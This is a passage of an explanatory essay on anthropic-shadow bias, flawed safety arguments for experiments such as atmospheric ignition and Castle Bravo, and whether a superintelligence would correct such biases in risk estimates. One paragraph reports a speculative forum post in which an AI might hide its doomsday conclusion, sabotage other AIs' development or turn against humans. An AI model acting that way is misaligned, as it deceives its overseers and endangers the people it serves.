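Turchin's main example is runaway global warming. In one simulation, a planet covered in water has a second fairly stable climate, a "moist greenhouse" with an average temperature of 57°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. The Earth has been 15°C warmer than now without entering that state, so a simple reading of its past suggests that the threshold is 15°C to 45°C of warming. Turchin divides this by ten to allow for the anthropic shadow and gets 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which the world could reach this century.

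Dividing by ten is the weakest step. Turchin assumes that the threshold shrinks in proportion to the planet's remaining life expectancy, but past good luck doesn't imply this. In his first example, the catastrophe is equally likely in any year, so a planet that has escaped for 45 half-lives is no more "overdue" or fragile than a new one. A long lucky streak would point to fragility only if something had been building up during it.

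Turchin also has to answer the argument that survival is evidence of safety. He imagines 10,000 dangerous planets, each with a 1% chance of survival, and ten safe planets that are certain to survive. About 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones survive, so an observer probably lives on a dangerous one. The arithmetic is correct, but survival cuts the ratio of dangerous to safe planets from 1,000:1 to about 10:1, so it is strong evidence of safety. The pessimistic conclusion comes from the starting numbers, which Turchin admits nobody knows.

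Some evidence about the climate also doesn't depend on whether the Earth has been lucky. Estimates of the carbon dioxide concentration needed for runaway warming range from about 3,400 to 30,000 parts per million, while the worst standard scenario reaches about 1,000 by 2100. Turchin replies that climate models are calibrated on the Earth's past. This calibration could bias some of their parameters, but how gases absorb heat doesn't depend on whether anyone survived.

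Past warming is harder to interpret. About 55 million years ago, the Earth warmed by at least 8°C and later cooled back to normal. Turchin suggests that this episode might have had a 99% chance of becoming runaway warming. He adds that today's warming is faster and that the seabed may hold ten times as much methane as it did then. Those differences would be just as worrying without an anthropic shadow.

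In the most extreme version of the argument, about 0.5°C of human-caused warming is enough to start runaway warming, and the world has already passed that point. No runaway has appeared, though Turchin thinks the full change could take anywhere from weeks to centuries. He wants research into emergency cooling, including nuclear explosions that would start forest fires or volcanic eruptions. By his own reasoning, such cooling would also be an unprecedented action on a planet that might be fragile.

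### A short record or a selected one

The short record creates far more uncertainty about the risk of nuclear war than observer selection does. If we start with a uniform prior, 77 years without a nuclear war leave a 90% chance that the yearly risk is between 0.07% and 3.8%, a more than 50-fold range. Correcting for selection raises the estimated risk by a factor of at most 1.11 if observers would survive a war with 90% probability, and 2.7 if we weight worlds by population and 5 billion people would die. Disagreement about how close the near misses came to war adds another factor of about 50 to the uncertainty.

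Runaway warming could leave no observers, so 1/Q sets no useful limit on the shadow. But industrial warming is happening for the first time, so even an observer on Mars, who would survive a runaway on Earth, would have only one unfinished case to study.

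## When the argument that an experiment is safe may be wrong

When people are about to do something that has never happened in nature, they have no past cases to count and must rely on theory, which can produce very small probabilities. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, who worked on the white dwarf argument, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC.

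*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a figure like this is the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Sandberg also co-wrote the paper that introduced the anthropic shadow, but that is a different problem.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let a be the risk that the argument arrives at, f the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and b the risk of disaster if it does. Then:

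total risk = (1 − f) × a + f × b

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at 10⁻¹². A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility that the report is sound adds just under 10⁻¹² to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a million times the report's figure. It would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

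The table keeps f and b at 1 in 1,000 and changes only the argued risk.

| Argued risk | Total risk | Total divided by argued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |

Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, and the total in the first row does fall slightly. But when the argued risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt will usually raise the estimate.

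The formula also applies to arguments that a disaster is impossible, in which case a is zero and the total is f × b. It applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself too. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the total in the example is still about one in ten million.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation, any of which can fail. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity and a model that includes the asteroid's position and speed but leaves out whatever seems not to matter, such as its internal structure. The astronomer then does the calculation. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory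 is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct.

Evidence on error rates is best for calculations. Studies of hospital drug charts find errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of these errors are in the dose, so hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

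Software also introduces errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

Ord and colleagues give examples of flawed theories and models, but no error rates for them. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, more than 100 times too young. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46.

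Retractions give a rough idea of how often whole papers fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest mistakes account for 62% of retractions. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

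None of this evidence comes from safety reports in physics, and many errors don't change an argument's conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' slip over the odds of surviving a 200,000-year wait, for example, didn't change theirs. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore a judgement. A figure as low as one in a trillion would be much harder to defend, especially for a long argument. The study that used exploding stars to bound the risk from strangelets took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

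### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Enough heat can make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which releases more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely".

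Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case in a classified report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test, Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Fast-moving electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The report's safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

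Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, in which every sufficiently energetic collision leads to fusion and each fusion releases as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an online guide to the calculation, reports that the safety factor still never fell below 1.6.

A margin of 1.6 is not much protection against a mistake, but the argument also relied on limits of temperature and energy. The factor fell to 1.6 only at billions of degrees, and the bomb could heat the air only to millions. To keep the reaction going, a ball of air 57 metres in radius would have to be that hot, which would take about 100 million times Trinity's energy. Even so, the report's conclusion leaves open the "distant possibility" of some less simple kind of burning and recommends more work.

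Bethe (1946) also used evidence from stars. The air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, and the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, so if they reacted quickly at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up or would be producing far more energy. Bethe regarded this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars depend on theory.

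The best-known figure for the risk has a doubtful origin. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". According to Time, he had been more cautious soon after the war, telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Horgan misreports Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

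If Compton did set such a limit, meeting it would have required f × b to be below three in a million, even if a calculation showed that ignition was impossible. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.3%, and with a 1 in 100 chance, it had to be below 0.03%.

Later experiments supported the physicists. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less often than the 1946 report had assumed. But Wiescher and Langanke note that the report left out one reaction that did occur, in which neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

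### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and other accounts range from 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

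The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. Only 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, the form they were counting on. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says they miscalculated because they did not realise how much this fuel would add to the yield. On the usual account, the extra energy came from the other form, lithium-7, which fast neutrons can split to make tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Ord and colleagues use this story as their main example of a model that left out something important.

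The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known.

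Castle Bravo is still a good example of argument error. Expert physicists with a lot at stake underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of more than two, and the accepted explanation for their mistake, repeated even in internal Los Alamos documents, seems to be wrong too. An error of that size in the 1946 calculation would have been enough to eliminate the smallest safety factor, 1.6, but not the factor of 100 million by which the bomb's energy fell short.

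### How dangerous is a flaw?

The hardest number to estimate is b, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. If f is 1 in 1,000, changing the estimate of b from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million lowers the estimated total risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

One way to think about b is as how dangerous the experiment would seem to someone who knew everything except the safety argument. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as the Brookhaven team pointed out about the loopholes in the strangelet case. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so b is tiny even if a proof that pencils are safe contains a mistake. Teller's worry deserved a higher value because nitrogen does release energy when it fuses.

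Ord and colleagues also calculated how small b would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, f × b has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if f, the chance of a flaw, is only 1 in 10,000, b has to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a value that low without a substantial argument, and that the LHC's safety report should therefore not settle the question.

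This seems too pessimistic about the LHC. Even if the safety argument failed, a disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true at once, such as extra dimensions and black holes that never evaporate, so there is reason to put b well below 0.15%. But this argument might also be wrong, and the calculation at least shows how much depends on it.

Leaving out such a speculative number, as some people would prefer, in practice treats b as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is just one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. The paper is mainly about AI, and it notes that the claimed probabilities of disaster in that field are far from tiny. In such cases, the formula makes much less difference (see the first row of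 the table).

### Making arguments more reliable

A second argument helps most when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. With b still at 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. But if one flaw in ten would ruin both arguments, perhaps because they rely on the same theory, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, so the second argument reduces it by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000.

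Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes for its several layers of argument. The evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars matters only if physicists are wrong about both whether such black holes evaporate and whether they keep their electric charge.

Repeating the work also helps, as Livermore's check on the Castle Bravo simulations did. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the experiment is dangerous, then having each criticise the other's work. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely. If the theory used to assess the risk also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can check whether those happen as often as it implies.

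Testing in stages works if trouble is likely to show up before it becomes fatal. The Oak Ridge measurements did this by examining the feared reaction a few nuclei at a time. Bethe wanted a detailed new analysis before any test of an improved bomb. By 1961, the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the atmosphere. But a safe test is evidence that the next one will be safe only if the two are similar. Castle Bravo came after nine years of nuclear tests, and its new fuel still behaved unexpectedly. Staged testing is also little use against a danger with a sharp threshold, because every test below the threshold looks equally safe.

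Outside review can catch what a team with a stake in the answer misses. Such review was hardly possible for atmospheric ignition. The 1946 report stayed secret until 1979, and Bethe says that even Compton never saw his calculations. Because of security rules, the Oak Ridge experimenters weren't told what their data were for. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in 1975, physicists replied with some irritation. But the US Department of Energy asked Livermore to reassess the danger, and Livermore's director reported that even extremely cautious calculations ruled out ignition.

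### Overconfidence without a selection effect

An error in the safety argument would mislead even someone whose life did not depend on the experiment. Suppose Jill is on Mars and reads a safety report about an experiment on Earth. She would survive a disaster on Earth and could observe it, so no selection effect distorts her evidence. But if she accepts a 10⁻¹² probability of disaster when she ought to believe 10⁻⁶, she underestimates the risk by a factor of a million, just as Jack would.

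External evidence can therefore remove an anthropic shadow but leave errors in the argument, and correcting for the shadow can introduce new ones. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that its safety case ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues count this omission as a proven flaw in an important safety argument, but note that the corrected bound depends on a complicated model of when planets formed, which could also be wrong. If Thomas is right that survival is good evidence of safety, the objection was the mistake. In either case, capable people published a faulty argument about whether an experiment could destroy the world.

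People survive most faulty safety arguments, so they can study how often such arguments occur. A selection effect could still distort estimates of b, because we have survived every flawed safety argument we know of. Thomas would count those survivals as evidence that b is low, but a defender of the anthropic shadow would not. However, people have run so few experiments of this kind that even Jill could learn little about b from the record.

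## Whether a superintelligence would inherit the bias or correct it

People may one day leave risk estimates like these to a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hardly anyone has written about whether an anthropic shadow would bias its estimates, so most of the answer has to come from applying the arguments about humans to a machine, and from tests of today's much weaker AI systems.

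### Machines as observers

According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a machine that estimates a quantity has to allow for selection if its ability to make the estimate is correlated with that quantity. Burock (2005) similarly argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that this kind of reasoning applies to anything that has passed through a filter.

Suppose researchers lower thermometers that melt at 100°C into volcanic vents. Every thermometer that comes back working will show less than 100°C, however hot the vents are. To correct for this, the researchers need to know how many thermometers they lowered, but they don't need a theory of what it is to be a thermometer.

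An AI that humans build on Earth exists only if humans survived long enough to build it, so its ability to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupted before then is correlated with the answer, just as ours is. Moving it to Mars wouldn't change this because, unlike Jill, it would still owe its existence to survival on Earth. Its later records could be more complete than ours, though, because an AI could keep running through a pandemic that killed everyone and record it. No machine could record vacuum decay.

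Nobody seems to have worked out what the rival views of anthropic shadow imply for a superintelligence. If Thomas is right that the two effects of survival cancel out, the AI should estimate risk from the record of past disasters without correcting for anthropic shadow. The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the same conclusion.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer depends on which observers the AI counts. In the example of the safe or dangerous planet, SSA gave odds of 3.25 to 1 in favour of "safe" when there were very many planets of one type and everyone counted. If each surviving planet later builds 100 billion AIs, and these count too, the odds fall to 1.09 to 1. If the AI counts only AIs and takes it for granted that some exist, the odds are even. So under SSA, a future with enormous numbers of AIs makes the anthropic shadow almost complete, including for any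 humans who count AIs as observers. AIs on the surviving planets could also shift the odds by planning to run more copies of themselves. This seems to be a flaw in the method, since such a plan shouldn't change an estimate of volcanic risk.

*Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?*, a speculative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that accepts SSA and counts only AIs. It would conclude from the doomsday argument that AIs have a 50% chance of coming to an end before their total number doubles again. The post warns that such an AI might hide this conclusion, sabotage the development of other AIs, or turn against both humans and other AIs. It estimates the added risk of catastrophe at about 0.1%, but describes the inputs as guesses.

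### An ideal learner that survives

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) is the closest thing to a formal treatment. It studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones a higher prior and updates by Bayes' theorem.

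At each step AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. If the environment returns nothing, the agent is dead. Under some of AIXI's hypotheses, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death.

Suppose the true environment has a 1% chance of killing the agent at each step, and AIXI also considers a harmless environment that is otherwise identical. Surviving a step is 0.99 times as probable in the dangerous environment as in the harmless one, so after 1,000 steps the odds have shifted by a factor of about 23,000 in favour of the harmless environment. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never shift back, because only the agent's death could reverse them and the agent can't learn from that. They call this an observation selection effect and find the result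 counterintuitive.

This seems less strange if we also count the agents that die. If many AIXI agents are split equally between the two environments, then after 1,000 steps all of those in the harmless environment will still be running, but only one in 23,000 of those in the dangerous environment will be. The survivors' odds of 23,000 to 1 that they are in the harmless environment match the true proportions among them. AIXI reasons like the traveller who goes back by the same rope bridge, and it does not correct for an anthropic shadow.

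The result depends on interpreting the shortfall as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that interpreting it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. AIXI would then be losing confidence in incomplete hypotheses, which may have nothing to do with danger.

Death is also harder to define for a machine. The LessWrong essay *Anthropically Blind* argues against the anthropic shadow, and its author points out in the discussion that a learning program "dies" when its training episode ends, in the sense that it makes no plans beyond that point, although its code still exists. If special rules of evidence applied to death, a programmer could change what the program ought to believe by calling the end of an episode a permanent pause.

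AIXI becomes sure of its safety only for the actions it takes. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, the agent can either do something harmless or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so however long it lives, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe. A superintelligence that had run safely for centuries would likewise have learned little about an experiment unlike any it had tried.

### What comes with the training data

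Today's language models learn mostly from text written by people, so they could pick up biases from what that text includes and what it leaves out. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that this happens with survivorship bias. Large companies that are still in business get more coverage than companies that failed, so a model trained on that coverage learns mainly what survivors are like. They cite one study in which models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence was mixed, and another in which models were more confident about larger companies.

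This is indirect evidence, because a preference for large companies isn't the same as a bias towards survivors. Kong and colleagues didn't test whether adding failed companies to the training text would remove the preference. Few people seem to be checking for survivorship bias. Only 1.2% of the 164 papers on language models in finance that they reviewed discussed it.

An AI trained on human writing has the same gap in its evidence as humans do. Its developers can add records of bankrupt companies to the training data, but they can't add text from planets where everyone died. Thomas disagrees with the 2010 paper about whether this gap biases estimates of risk. If it doesn't, an AI could still learn an unnecessary correction from its training text, which includes the 2010 paper's formula and the warnings based on it.

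Forecasting data can have the opposite problem. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, perhaps one has happened and the other 99 are undecided. Anyone who looks only at the settled questions will find one 10% forecast, for an event that happened, and might conclude that the forecasts were much too low.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after he collected the data, and in all 35 the event had already happened. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. An AI trained on such data would learn to give probabilities that are too high, whereas an anthropic shadow would make them too low. The remedy is to use only questions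 whose deadlines have passed.

Models may also copy human risk estimates directly. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect the training data, including published expert surveys, rather than independent judgment.

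### How well AI systems judge rare events

AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in its tests. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them. An earlier review of 11 analyses, *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that previous claims of parity did not rule out luck or leaked answers.

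But these tests provide little evidence of accuracy on rare catastrophes. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says one in a thousand. This thousandfold error worsens the expected score by only about 0.000001.

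*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, without letting them search for information. On recent questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always giving the average frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The gaps between these scores are thousands of times larger than the penalty for misjudging the one-in-a-million event.

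*Scalable Delphi* (2026) has a similar limitation. It used panels of language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and found calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That is good for success rates, but an error of two percentage points is 20,000 times as large as a risk of one in a million.

Weather records provide a more encouraging test, because thousands are broken every year. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts for 2022 against local temperature records going back to 1979. For every 100 heat records expected from the best AI model's three-day forecasts, 97 occurred. For every 100 expected from the leading physics-based system's forecasts, 148 occurred, so that system underestimated the probability of records.

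An earlier study found that AI models underestimate records, but it tested models that give a single forecast, roughly the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low on days selected because they were extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested models that give a range of outcomes and found that, as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

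So a learned model can give good probabilities for events that are missing from its data for a particular place. This is probably because heat that would set a record in one town has usually occurred elsewhere, and the model's training data includes those cases. There are no such examples for terminal catastrophes.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models can do worse when a trend suddenly breaks. In one experiment, they gave 27 models data from the rising part of a simulated epidemic and had them forecast the rest. The more capable models extended the exponential growth more aggressively and made larger errors when an intervention ended it. When growth before a similar break was linear, the more capable models did better.

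The same problem appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices, measles and hyperinflation. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. Yes-or-no questions scored in the usual way didn't reveal the problem.

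These models overestimated growth, which is a different error from underestimating the risk of a catastrophe. But they allowed for a break in the pattern and gave it too little weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether they rely as heavily on a long run of safe experiments.

### What greater ability could fix

A superintelligence should be able to avoid plain mistakes in reasoning, such as leaving out a base rate. It could also learn more from the same record. Suppose a disaster happens whenever two coins both land heads, and only then. Each coin is either fair or always lands tails. In ten tosses of the pair, each coin has landed heads several times, but never both on the same toss. The rule of succession, which uses only the absence of disasters, gives a risk of 1/12 for the next toss. But since each coin has landed heads, both must be fair, so the risk is 1/4. This example, adapted from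 the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, needs no special rule about death, since the answer would be the same if two heads won a diamond.

More external evidence would help estimate the risk of many natural hazards. The seven other planets in the solar system gave an upper bound of about one planet-destroying disaster per 11 billion years. If an AI surveyed a million planets elsewhere, each four billion years old, and found them all intact, the rule of three would lower the bound to about one per 1,300 trillion years. Such a survey would not help with vacuum decay, because every observer sees an undamaged sky.

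Better physics could make counting past events less important. A more accurate theory might show that our vacuum is stable, or that a proposed experiment can't produce the conditions for vacuum decay. Laplace made the same point about the sunrise, arguing that someone who understands what causes it can be much more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than someone who only counts past sunrises.

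Simulation helps when researchers can run the system, or an accurate copy of it, as often as needed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs whose probability may be as low as one in a billion. Waiting for one to appear would take far too many runs. One method breaks the event into a series of less unlikely steps and estimates the chance of each, given the previous one. If there are nine steps, each with a one in ten chance, 1,000 runs per step are enough for a rough estimate, which makes 9,000 runs in total instead of billions.

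A simulation of an untried experiment is only as reliable as the theory behind it. If the theory leaves out the dangerous reaction, even a billion simulated runs will not show it. The simulation reduces calculation errors but not other errors in the argument, so the estimate of total risk still has to include the chance that the argument is flawed.

### A thousand safe experiments

Suppose a superintelligence has run 1,000 experiments of kinds that neither people nor nature had tried before, and none caused a disaster. With no theory to go on, it treats them as trials with the same unknown risk, h. If it starts with a uniform prior, the rule of succession gives a risk of 1/1,002 for the next experiment, or about 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster in the next m experiments after n safe ones is:

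m / (n + m + 1)

For another 1,000 experiments this is 1,000/2,001, or 50%.

A uniform prior is not the only one that statisticians regard as neutral. If every chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable, then every value of the *odds* is not, so the prior depends on how we choose to express the risk. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors either way. For a hazard rate, Jeffreys' prior is proportional to 1/√(h(1 − h)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The risk on the next trial is then 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.05%, and the risk over the next m trials is approximately:

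1 − √(n / (n + m))

That is 29% for another 1,000 experiments. A third option is to give equal weight to every power of ten between one in a trillion and 1.

| Prior | Probability it gave to 1,000 safe experiments | Risk on the next one | Risk over the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys' | 1.8% | 0.05% | 29% |
| Equal weight per power of ten | 73% | 0.005% | 3.4% |
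| Disaster is impossible | 100% | 0 | 0 |

More careful reasoning about the same record won't settle which prior is right. The priors differ mainly in the probability they assign to risks well below one in a thousand, and the record provides little evidence for distinguishing such risks. The chance of 1,000 safe experiments is 90% if the risk per experiment is one in 10,000 and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

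The AI needs some reason beyond a clean record to think that very low risks are common or rare, because any clean record favours whichever prior puts the most weight near zero. Jeffreys' prior made 1,000 safe experiments about 18 times as probable as the uniform prior did. If the AI chose the prior that best predicted the record, it would choose the one on which disaster is impossible.

Treating the AI's survival as uninformative would make the estimate worse. If any disaster would have destroyed the AI and everyone else, a strict believer in the anthropic shadow would ignore the record of safe experiments. The uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior both start with an average risk of 50%, so the estimated risk of the next experiment would still be 50% after 1,000 safe ones.

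More experiments would eventually lower the estimate, but the AI would have to take the risk to measure it. With the uniform prior, it would need about a million safe experiments to bring the estimate down to one in a million, and it would put the chance of a disaster along the way at 99.9%. With Jeffreys' prior, it would need half a million, and the chance would be about 96%.

All these figures also assume that the experiments are alike. Suppose 990 of them were new chemical reactions and ten created conditions found nowhere in nature. If the next experiment also creates such conditions, the uniform prior gives 1/12, or 8.3%, when the AI counts only those ten, compared with 0.1% when it counts all 1,000. If the next experiment is unlike any of them, no earlier trials count and the formula gives 1/2, which reflects only the prior.

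Deciding which experiments belong together requires a theory of what could go wrong, and that theory may also be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) deliberately creates this problem in a test of AI agents. A rare and risky kind of task is usually missing from the tasks used to fit a forecast but appears later, so the forecast is too low. A superintelligence could easily create the same problem by accident if it began with the experiments that looked safest and moved on to more extreme ones.

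### Choosing the option that looks safest

A superintelligence would probably compare many possible experiments and choose among those with the lowest estimated risks. Even if its estimates are right on average, the experiment with the lowest estimate is likely to be one whose risk it has underestimated. Smith and Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose 100 experiments each have a true risk of one in a million. The AI's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten and are as likely to be too high as too low, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 300 times too low. If the AI compares a million experiments instead, the lowest estimate will be about 70,000 times too low. An AI that can think of more options therefore needs a larger correction.

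A Bayesian agent corrects for this by treating its first estimate as evidence about the risk and combining it with a prior. Let m be the average risk of such experiments and e the estimate for one of them, both as powers of ten. If the true risks have a variance of v around m and the errors have a variance of u, the corrected estimate is:

m + (e − m) × v / (v + u)

If the true risks also vary by about a factor of ten around one in a million, v and u are equal and the correction moves an estimate halfway to one in a million on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of one in a billion becomes about one in 32 million. The average risk of experiments with that estimate is higher still, about one in 8 million, because a few of them are much more dangerous than the rest.

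After this correction, choosing the lowest figure no longer introduces a bias, because each corrected figure already allows for the tendency of very low estimates to be too low.

The correction works only if the AI knows roughly how large its errors are. Suppose it believes that its estimates are typically within about 25% of the truth, when they are typically off by a factor of ten. It will then correct an estimate of one in a billion only to about one in 930 million. Comparing past estimates with what happened would reveal the mistake for common events, but this can't be done for disasters that have never happened. The formula also assumes that errors for different experiments are independent. If the estimates all rest on the same mistaken theory, they could all be too low, and so could their average.

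### A single decision-maker

Outsiders have often found errors in risk estimates. Kent, who was not part of the Brookhaven team, questioned the team about loopholes in its case against strangelets, and a second laboratory checked the Castle Bravo simulations. If one superintelligence made all the decisions about such risks, there might be nobody else to find its errors.

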